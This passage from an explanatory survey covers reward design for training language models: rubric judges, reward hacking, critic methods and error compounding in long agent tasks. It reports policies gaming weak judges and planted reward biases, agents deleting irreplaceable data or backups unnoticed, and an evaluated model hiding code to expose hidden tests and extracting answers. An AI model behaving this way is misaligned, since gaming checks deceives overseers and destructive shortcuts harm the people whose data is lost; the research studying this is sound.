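*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measures how much of the difficulty comes from the missing standard. When the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given the rubric along with the prompt, its answers to medical questions scored 0.75. In a training run with a weak judge, the policy stayed more than 0.45 below that level when it was given only the prompt. The model could already write most of what the criteria asked for, but it didn't have the criteria.

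### How well judges agree with experts

Experts who mark the same answer often disagree, so perfect agreement with them is not a sensible target for a judge. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements on 29,511 cases. Each case was one criterion applied to one answer, and physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of them. Pairs of physicians agreed 55 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark category, and physicians agreed with GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, at rates in the same range.

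These rates sound more reassuring than they are. Physicians marked 77 per cent of the criteria as met, so a judge that answered "met" every time would agree with them 77 per cent of the time. Two physicians who marked at random at that rate would disagree on

$$2\times0.77\times0.23\approx 35\%$$

of the cases. The observed 22.5 per cent removes only a little over a third of this chance disagreement. The calculation is approximate, since some cases had more than two graders.

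Researchers therefore often use macro-F1, which averages a judge's separate scores on the "met" and "not met" verdicts. Always answering "met" would score about 0.44 here, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MAM-AI* (2026), which tests a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows why the separation matters. On 6,853 physician-labelled judgements, lenient models were almost perfect on criteria the physicians had marked as met but did very badly on those marked not met. In training, such a judge would often accept answers that should fail. A stronger model didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 was too strict, and the share of criteria it marked as met was nearly 19 points lower than the physicians' share.

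Most of the disagreement among physicians comes from particular cases rather than particular graders. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question was unsettled. Prompts with fuller information might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

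In other medical studies, the model falls short of the experts. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.89, while the rubric-based grader agreed with them at 0.76. The grader still matched the physicians much more closely than a model that judged without a rubric, with case scores that correlated with theirs at 0.54 rather than 0.26. In *MedRealMM* (2026), three model judges agreed with physicians about as well as with one another, but GPT-5 matched the physicians less closely on desirable features than on faults. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little.

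The studies use different prompts and measures, so their figures can't be ranked against each other. They suggest that a model judge can look as good as an expert when experts disagree but clearly worse when they agree. Agreement among model judges doesn't show that they grade as well as experts either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with each other but not with people.

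### What happens when a policy trains against the judge

All these comparisons use a fixed set of answers, but during training the answers change in whatever direction the judge rewards.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen's answers to HealthBench's hardest questions. The stronger judge's score rose to 31.2 per cent at around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2 over the last third of training, while the training judge's score climbed to 72. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46. A uniformly harsher judge would not explain these results, because one score fell while the other rose. However, the stronger judge is still a model, and its errors may also change as the answers do.

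The better judge costs 20 times as much, and training requires a verdict on every rollout, so developers don't just train against it.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge on medical questions, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the stronger judge. Under the weak judge, it grew in the same way for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

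On fixed medical answers marked by experts, however, the two judges' scores had been much closer. Their macro-F1 scores were 76.3 and 80.2 out of 100, and the panel members scored about the same as the stronger judge, between 79.7 and 80.9. A developer choosing between the two judges by their agreement with experts would have seen a difference of about four points and might well have picked the cheaper one.

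The judges made several recurring types of error. They gave full credit for half of a compound criterion, counted something as stated when the answer only implied it, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. In the treatment example, an answer that named the antibiotic but not its dose might still earn all 5 points for the first criterion. Splitting that criterion in two would remove that opportunity for error, but the other types could still occur. The stronger judge made the same types of error in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

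In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted biases in the reward to see which ones a policy would find. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise of itself. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it, because ordinary training was also making that feature more common. After training on health questions, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 per cent on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus.

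Yang and colleagues propose a simple defence. At each training step they drop a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria and score every answer to a prompt on the rest. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then gets no reward on the steps that omit that criterion. Another version drops near-duplicate criteria together. With half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 2 points higher on health questions and 7 points higher on science questions.

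The scores still fell after their peak, by about 16 points on science, and the peaks were about the same with or without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run near step 200 would have given a better science policy than continuing with dropout to step 600. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal for this that doesn't need an outside judge. They have the policy write answers when it is given the rubric, then measure the probability it assigns to those same answers when given only the prompt. As long as that probability keeps getting closer to the one it assigns with the rubric, the policy is learning what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. They ran each configuration only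 once, so we don't know how much the timing would vary.

### Correct marks for worse answers

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important, as the blood-thinner example shows. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the same three leading models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, with and without the rubric. After medical training under the stronger judge, the models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

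On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by about 1 point but worsened factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. Answers became almost three times as long. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only about 9 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could go wrong.

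The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral, however, because the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several errors. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it works against the kind of answer that training produced. Physicians comparing the same pairs without these instructions might prefer the original less often.

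Physicians' answers also score poorly on rubrics. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of their cases, and other physicians judged that the answers met only 34 per cent of the criteria. The leading models met between 40 and 52 per cent, according to a GPT-5.1 judge that the researchers consider strict. The comparison isn't fair, because different graders marked the two groups and more than half of the physicians who wrote or marked the answers were residents. But a policy trained on a rubric with 30 criteria learns to cover all of them, including many points that a busy doctor would leave out.

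Several defences try to improve the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training begins. Others, such as DR Tulu, a system for research reports, revise the criteria during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite DR Tulu for the argument that a rubric written in advance misses faults that emerge only as the policy changes. A rubric can be revised by comparing two current answers and turning the difference between them into a new criterion. Comparing answers A and B could produce the missing rule about other medicines, but only if whoever compares them notices that the advice is dangerous.

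### Comparing answers with each other

It may be easier to judge which of two short stories is better than to write criteria for grading them. Suppose the model being trained writes eight stories from one prompt. A judge compares every pair, which makes 28 comparisons, or 56 if it reads each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the story it sees first. Each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so a story that beats five of the other seven gets 0.71.

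Comparing stories with each other suits GRPO, which uses only the differences within a group. But one of eight dull stories still wins, and the reward doesn't show that they are all dull. Comparison also takes more judgments than marking each story once, unless the judge compares each with a single reference story.

Comparing answers doesn't remove the judge's preferences. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model compares pairs of answers, one of the policies that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for praising itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without that reward. But it scored lower on a test of following instructions, 23.7 to 33.3. The researchers suspect that the judge model happened to favor its habits. Among the policies trained on health questions, the one that praised itself scored lower on Arena-Hard too.

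### Naming one flaw and checking it

A judge that marks a whole answer has to decide many things at once. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) divides the work between a language-model critic and an outside validator. In the first experiment, the policy writes a short biography and the critic names one claim it expects to be wrong, such as a date of birth. The validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0, and if it is right, the rewards are reversed. Both models train on these rewards.

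The reasoning is that an answer satisfies every criterion exactly when it satisfies the one it is most likely to fail. If $R(c)$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise,

$$\prod_c R(c)=\min_c R(c),$$

so a perfect critic would need only one check to decide whether the answer is free of faults. A real critic sometimes picks a fact that is true and misses one that is false, and the policy then gets a reward it doesn't deserve.

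With Qwen3-8B as the policy writing eight-sentence biographies, the share of stated facts that were correct rose from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 per cent with 5.7 times as many checks. It produced slightly more correct facts per biography, but also more wrong ones. The test covered only 50 people, all with Wikipedia pages.

The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it in a run with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the share of correct facts was slightly higher, at 82.5 per cent instead of 81.7. But the biographies contained only about 18 correct facts instead of 22, because the policy had learned to avoid errors by making fewer claims. The validator matters even more. When random verdicts replaced it, the policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

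In programming, the critic proposes a test that it predicts the code will fail. This method raised the average score on a set of benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for a policy trained on the existing tests. The critic's method ran 192,000 tests during training, while training on the existing tests ran 7.86 million. Much of that reduction came from using only 2,000 of about 22,000 problems, but the critic's method also ran fewer tests per problem, roughly 96 compared with 357.

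A critic could catch the fault in answer B by pointing to the sentence about the blood thinner, and a comparison with the discharge letter would confirm the error. But if the critic objected that the summary would frighten an anxious patient, no outside check could settle the point. The method reduces the number of checks a trainer needs, but each criticism must still be checkable.

### Scoring by the likelihood of a reference answer

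Another kind of reward, used by the method RLPR, dispenses with the judge and measures how likely the policy is to produce a reference answer. In a simple version, the policy receives a prompt $x$ and writes out its reasoning $z$. The trainer then puts the reference answer $y^*$ after that reasoning and reads off the probability that the policy assigns to each of its $n$ tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. The reward is the average:

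$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\pi_\theta\big(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t}\big).$$

Suppose the reference answer is "stop after five days" and each word is one token. If the model assigns those words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 after one line of reasoning, the reward is their average, 0.75. After worse reasoning, the probabilities might be 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, for a reward of 0.50. The score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it requires no rubric.

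The method requires a reference answer for every prompt, so the task is no longer easy to pose. It also measures closeness to one wording, so reasoning that leads to "take the last tablet on Friday" might be just as good but score lower. The method should work best for short answers that leave little choice of words. In a two-page health plan, most words are predictable from the ones just before them, whatever the policy's reasoning was. A sound plan that differs from the reference would also score badly.

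### Relying on skills to carry over

Developers could avoid all these substitutes by training only on tasks that can be checked reliably and counting on the skill to carry over to advice, writing and research. The tools for such training are better developed. Huang and colleagues note that most methods for adapting tasks to a model's ability work only with verifiable tasks or need people to maintain quality.

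In a study that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. A program can test whether an experiment's code runs, but it took people who knew the question well to decide whether the experiment answered it. Two cases don't show how often agents fail this way or whether different training would have helped.

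DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor use of language also counts against relying on checkable tasks alone. A study described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, supports using them as one part of training. It found that verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones worked better together than either did alone. Adding rubrics should have made little difference if training on mathematics had been enough for the open questions.

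The GPQA result of Gunjal and colleagues measures transfer in the opposite direction, from open-ended science questions to an exam with an answer key. Wang and colleagues tested their policies on WritingBench, a writing benchmark where Qwen3-4B scored 4.5 before training. Even without any planted bias, the policy trained to follow instructions scored 4.4 and the one trained on health questions scored 4.1. In this single run with a small model, skill at one kind of open-ended work didn't carry over to another. None of these experiments involved training a policy on mathematics or code alone and then measuring its advice or writing, so they are only indirect evidence on the central question.

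In an online discussion, Pfau guessed that a developer would most likely need 3 to 10 times as many olympiad problems to match training on a looser task, such as comparing the clarity of two proofs. He gave no measurements, and he added that the ratio would not be constant because of diminishing returns.

If the guess is right, carry-over could be expensive even where tasks are free. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 of computing per task. At that rate, training on 3 to 10 mathematics problems would cost $7,200 to $24,000, while training on one task written by an expert for $750 would cost $3,150 in total. This comparison assumes that both kinds of task need the same computing, leaves out the cost of judging the open-ended answers, and counts the benefit to only one kind of open-ended work. If the same mathematics problems improved twenty kinds at once, they could be cheaper, because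 the developer would pay for them only once.

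## How a long task multiplies the steps nobody checks

Most verifiers check only the final result of a task. If an agent takes 500 steps to move a company's records to a new system, the verifier may compare the finished database with the expected one, but nobody reads the steps that produced it. Some mistakes in those steps will get past the check. As tasks get longer, a larger share of passing runs will contain one, even if the agent is no more likely to make a mistake at each step.

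Suppose a task takes $H$ steps. The agent slips on each step with probability $e$, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a slip. The final check catches each slip with probability $d$, and a rollout passes if the check catches nothing. A rollout is then free of slips with probability $(1-e)^H$. To pass, it needs every step to be either correct, which has probability $1-e$, or wrong in a way that the check misses, which has probability $e(1-d)$. These add up to $1-ed$, so a rollout passes with probability $(1-ed)^H$, and the share of passing rollouts that are clean is

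$$\left(\frac{1-e}{1-ed}\right)^{H}.$$

The table uses a slip rate of 1 per cent and a check that catches 80 per cent of slips. These values are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Steps | Rollouts with no slip (%) | Rollouts that pass (%) | Clean share of passing rollouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5 | 66.9 | 90 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 82 |
| 200 | 13.4 | 20.1 | 67 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 36 |

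The verifier passes 16 per cent of flawed rollouts at 50 steps but only 1.2 per cent at 500, because a long flawed rollout usually contains several errors and the verifier has to catch only one. The share of passed rollouts that are clean still falls as tasks get longer, because clean rollouts become rare faster than the pass rate for flawed ones drops. False accepts cause the same problem on hard tasks with a single result.

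The clean share is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and $m$ is the average number of slips per rollout that the check would miss. That average is 0.1 at 50 steps and 1 at 500. To keep the clean share at 90 per cent over 500 steps, the check would have to miss only 2 per cent of slips instead of 20.

Real agents differ from this model. They correct some of their mistakes, their mistakes tend to cluster, and a final check may cover a smaller share of a longer task.

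### Whether failures compound

The formula for clean rollouts is also a popular explanation of why agents fail at long tasks. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that succeeds at each of four independent repairs 80 per cent of the time. It should complete all four about $0.8^4$, or 41 per cent, of the time, so a score near that level doesn't reveal any weakness specific to long tasks. If it completed all four only 10 per cent of the time, something about the longer task would have to explain the difference, such as damage from earlier edits.

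In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not an established law. One of their examples is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it broke down and rarely recovered, whereas independent errors would produce a steadier decline.

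Toby Ord proposed a version of the null model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that time, doubling the length squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. Later analyses found that success fell more slowly than this, and Ord concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

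Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates alone can't establish that an agent's failure rate declines during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant 1 per cent chance of failing per minute on half of all tasks and a constant 10 per cent chance on the rest. It completes 63 per cent of ten-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 39 per cent of twenty-minute tasks (0.63 squared). It actually completes 47 per cent, mostly from the easier half, so the failure rate seems to decline although it is constant within every task.

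Repeated attempts provide a better test. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to pass a task on both of two attempts as to pass a task twice as long on one attempt. In the example, both chances are 47 per cent. Zhao applied this test to data from METR, which gives people and AI agents the same tasks. In the first release of the data, five frontier models passed both attempts more often than a constant or declining failure rate would allow. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

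This could mean that the failure rate rises during a task, or only that the time a task takes a person is a loose guide to how hard it is for a model. Both readings depend on assumptions that the data can't verify. Zhao also cites a finding that, in 83 per cent of model–task pairs, the model either passed every attempt or failed every one. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60 per cent. Much of the failure on long tasks may therefore come from tasks that a model can't do.

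*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of task length more directly by varying it, using chains of up to 20 subtasks in which an agent sends requests to simulated online services. Nineteen models passed 93 per cent of the single subtasks and 74 per cent of the 20-subtask chains, excluding chains that no model passed. The pass rate on long chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the pass rates on their subtasks. If errors were independent, a 93 per cent success rate would fall to 74 per cent after only about four subtasks.

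This is partly because agents didn't have to complete all 20 subtasks. The grader checks the last subtask and any earlier ones whose results it depends on, and the passing rollouts made a median of only 14 requests. Most failures also came at the end. In 77 per cent of the failed rollouts, the agent had put the simulated service into the correct final state but reported the wrong answer.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) presents evidence in the opposite direction, from 23,392 rollouts by ten models. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8 per cent of short tasks. That rate predicts 33 per cent on tasks about four times as long, but the model passed only 22.2 per cent of them. The paper suggests that agents persist in a mistake once they have made it. However, the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3 to 50.5 per cent, while the same calculation predicts a fall to about 34. This comparison is imprecise because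 it averages over unequal models, but the faster decline clearly doesn't apply to every model.

### After the first mistake

You can't tell from a pass rate how many passing rollouts contain a mistake, so somebody has to read the steps. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, did this for 2,518 rollouts. Most were terminal tasks, which they call computer use, and the rest were SWE-bench repairs and analyses of biological data. A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each rollout, and a third settled disagreements.

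| | Software engineering (%) | Computer use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4 | 58.1 |
| Agent solves the task despite a mistake | 72 | 19 |

Because mistakes cluster, more rollouts are free of them than the simple model predicts for the same number of mistakes. At the rates for software engineering, about 4.8 per cent of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If those mistakes were spread at random, 23 per cent of 30-step rollouts would contain none. With clustering, the figure is about 40 per cent. The other rollouts each contain more mistakes, which makes them harder to correct.

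These figures don't prove that one mistake causes the next. A wrong step may just mean the task is hard, so the agent's next step was likely to be wrong anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites better evidence from repeated rollouts. With the model and task held fixed, an agent that made an unusual request was 22.7 percentage points more likely to make another one next.

Mistakes in later steps also tend to result from earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues had a language model classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a rollout to 39 per cent in the last third. In 84.1 per cent of the failed rollouts in software and computer use, the final step looked correct on its own.

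In rollouts with a first mistake, the agent never solved the task 69.5 per cent of the time and never noticed the mistake 38.5 per cent of the time. Recovery seems to depend heavily on the environment. In software engineering, agents failed to catch 76 per cent of their mistakes through their own reasoning, but failing tests and error messages exposed many of them. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it.

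Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery figures as directional because the samples are smaller, and about 43 per cent of failures had no single turning point. They count an agent as recovered if its final result passed the benchmark's check. SWE-bench's tests are known to pass some wrong solutions, so the 72 per cent probably includes mistakes the tests missed as well as mistakes the agents repaired.

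*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model to show why repair matters. An agent is either on course, off course because of an error, or permanently failed. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance per step of going off course and, while off course, a 5 per cent chance per step of failing permanently. If it never gets back on course, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 steps. Halving its error rate raises that to about 9 per cent. Keeping the original error rate but giving it a 15 per cent chance per step of recovering raises it to about 30 per cent. The numbers are again illustrative, but an agent that makes more mistakes can still be more reliable if it is better at recovering from them.

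### When agents check their own work

An agent can't repair a mistake that nobody has found, and agents spend little effort looking. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 193 rollouts on terminal tasks, totalling 4,842 steps. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the agents' output into planning, acting, verifying and other work. Verification made up at most 14 per cent of the output. It was nearly absent early in a rollout and peaked in the final segment.

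This timing limits what the agent can do about a problem. If it chose the wrong file format at step 10 and checks its work at step 290 of 300, it may have to redo almost everything. The evidence is also harder to find by then. Over a rollout, the average number of earlier steps on record grew from about 5 to about 30, while the number relevant to the current work grew only from 1.4 to 3.0.

Shen and colleagues divided the rollouts into thirds by how much of the output went to verification. The pass rate was 36 per cent in the lowest third and 74 per cent in the highest, and every passing rollout included some verification. This comparison can't establish that more checking produces better work, because an agent that gets stuck may never have anything to verify. The thirds also mix rollouts from three models and three versions of the surrounding software, so a stronger model could both check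 more and pass more often. A better experiment would require the same model to check its work at fixed points in some rollouts but not in others.

### What the final check leaves out

In the simple model, the check catches the same share of slips however long the task is. That is probably optimistic, since a longer task gives the agent more files, accounts and records to change, while the verifier may still look at only a few results. Suppose the check catches every slip in 40 steps of any task and ignores the rest. It catches 80 per cent of slips in a 50-step task but only 8 per cent in a 500-step task. With the same slip rate of 1 per cent, 67 per cent of the 500-step rollouts would pass, but only about 1 per cent of those would be free of slips. The pass rate would be the same for the 50-step task, so the agent would look equally reliable on both.

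Steps that the check ignores often don't matter. In the chains that Wan and colleagues built, for example, an agent could skip subtasks that nothing else depended on. But an ignored step can also do damage. One agent that Rahman and colleagues describe ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded and the rollout passed, even though the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and lost weeks of computation.

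Across the rollouts, 65 actions were judged unsafe. None was necessary for the task, and 75 per cent were irreversible. This is a small number for so many rollouts, but the language models that judged the actions often disagreed about which ones were unsafe. A simple search for dangerous commands missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions, so a verifier can't rely on a simple scan of the record to find them.

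Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, deliberately lengthened tasks in four settings and collected more than 3,100 rollouts. As the tasks grew, planning errors and lost information became the dominant causes of failure. In one of their examples, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. A fault halfway through the transfer would have destroyed the data, but if the transfer had gone well, a check of the new database would have passed the work. To catch the early deletion, the builder would have had to think of the backup and add a check for it before training began.

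### One score for hundreds of steps

Training has to learn from the same final score. The information in a pass-or-fail score, in bits, is at most

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the pass rate. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the policy passes half the time. At the 1.8 per cent pass rate of the 500-step example, it is about 0.13 bits.

Identifying one faulty step among 500 takes $\log_2 500$, or about 9 bits of information. With pass-or-fail scores alone, that would take at least nine rollouts at a pass rate of one half, and at least about 70 at 1.8 per cent. These are lower limits, which assume that no score repeats information from another. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve the reward or the blame.

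GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, so it doesn't separate slips from correct steps. In the 500-step example, a failed rollout contains about 5 slips on average, and training makes the other 495 or so steps less likely too. A passing rollout contains about one slip on average, and training makes that slip more likely.

Over enough rollouts, these errors average out, because correct steps occur more often in rollouts that pass and slips occur more often in those that fail. But the longer the task, the less any one step affects the chance of passing. In the 50-step task, a rollout has a 67 per cent chance of passing if a particular step is correct and a 13 per cent chance if it is a slip. In the 500-step task, the chances are 1.8 and 0.4 per cent. The difference shrinks from 54 percentage points to about 1.5, so it takes far more rollouts to detect. And about 86 per cent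 of the time, all eight rollouts in a group would fail, leaving no passing rollout to compare with the failures.

Training on long tasks can still teach general habits. Suppose that running the tests after every edit halves the slip rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Over 400 steps, this raises the pass rate from 1.8 to about 13 per cent, which is much easier to detect in training than the effect of a single step. The habit affects hundreds of steps at once, so the policy doesn't have to learn which of them mattered. A final score is much less useful for correcting a rare mistake that matters at only one point in the task.

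Chen and colleagues found the same concern throughout the research they surveyed. As tasks get longer, it becomes harder to tell from a single final result what the agent did well or badly, and researchers increasingly try to score the intermediate steps instead.

### Building and measuring tasks that take days

A training task has to be solvable and its verifier has to work, and both are harder to establish for a long task. Wan and colleagues tested each of their subtasks automatically. The grader had to fail an agent that did nothing, pass the reference solution, and fail that solution after a program had corrupted the evidence for each check. A model then had to complete the subtask in at least three of ten attempts.

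The researchers used a program to confirm that the reference solutions still passed when joined together. They did not require a model to solve the assembled chains, and 18 of the 226 were not passed by any model in the study. Those chains may be very hard, or their instructions may omit something that the grader requires, and the researchers leave the question open. A reviewer then tried to fool the grader and found six ways, all caused by programming errors that the automatic tests had missed. Only one person tried this, and only once, so there may be more.

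The length of a task is also hard to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Measuring it requires timing people on the tasks, which takes a few minutes for a short task but days of a skilled person's work for a long one. Most benchmarks don't include these timings. Chen and colleagues looked at about fifteen well-known benchmarks and found that only GAIA reported clear human times for each level of difficulty.

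In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR also changed or removed some older tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong, or reward hacking was easy. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the strongest models had nearly exhausted the enlarged set.

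ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the uncertainty in human completion times matters. If the times are all off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 or 23. The doubling rate is much more reliable and changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling rate.

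Even when human completion times are accurate, difficulty for a model doesn't rise evenly with them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but steadily harder beyond that. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

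Cheating caused much more uncertainty in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In July 2026, agents under evaluation went further and acted outside their task, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

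METR has since relied less on a single number. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November it published a broader study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

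According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

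Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what agents can do, because machines can score only tasks with clear-cut results. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI completes much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with 80 per cent success, also grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The two are hard to compare, because employees may give a better model harder work, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the model improved.

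## Checking a long task before it ends

When a 500-step task is scored only at the end, the score comes too late for the agent to repair its mistakes, and the trainer can't tell which step caused a failure. Builders can therefore add checks along the way. A score for an intermediate step or result is called a process reward, and it usually supplements the outcome reward, which scores the final result. At the end of the task, builders can also compare the changes the agent leaves behind with the changes it had permission to make. This can reveal damage from steps that no other test covers.

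| What the verifier checks | Who supplies the standard | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | The task's builder, usually with a reference solution | Separate tests for every task |
| Intermediate files and claims | Someone who writes rules for one kind of evidence, such as citations | A checker for each field and a full record of the evidence |
| Every step, using a learned model | People who label steps, or an answer key that lets a program label them | The labels, then a model's verdict on each step |
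| The whole final state | The builder, who lists the permitted changes | A record of the state before and after, and a list that allows for harmless changes |

### Four milestones in a data analysis

Suppose a city has opened a bus lane and wants to know how much time it saves. The agent gets two files, one with 1,000 trips from before the lane opened and one with 1,000 trips from after. The average trip took 30 minutes before and 27 minutes after, so the right answer is a saving of 3 minutes. The builder writes a test for each of four milestones and runs it as soon as the agent reaches that milestone:

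1. The combined table contains all 2,000 trips, with no duplicates.
2. Every trip has the right label, "before" or "after".
3. The results table gives a saving within 0.1 minutes of the right answer.
4. The report gives the same saving as the results table.

Each milestone is worth 0.25. Rollout A passes the first three tests but wrongly reports that trips became 3 minutes longer. Rollout B combines the files, misreads the dates, labels many trips wrongly and runs out of time. An outcome score that checks only the report gives both 0, so comparing them gives GRPO no training signal. Their milestone scores are 0.75 and 0.25, which give advantages of +1 for A and −1 for B.

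Rollout C also passes the first three tests. The agent then tidies a chart by removing every trip longer than an hour, and saves the results table again. This removes 50 trips from before the lane opened but only 10 from after, because the lane mainly prevented long delays. If the removed trips averaged 70 minutes, the two averages become 27.9 and 26.6 minutes, which shrinks the saving to about 1.3 minutes. The report repeats that figure and passes the fourth test.

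| Rollout | Milestone score, each test run once | Milestone score, all tests rerun at the end | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |

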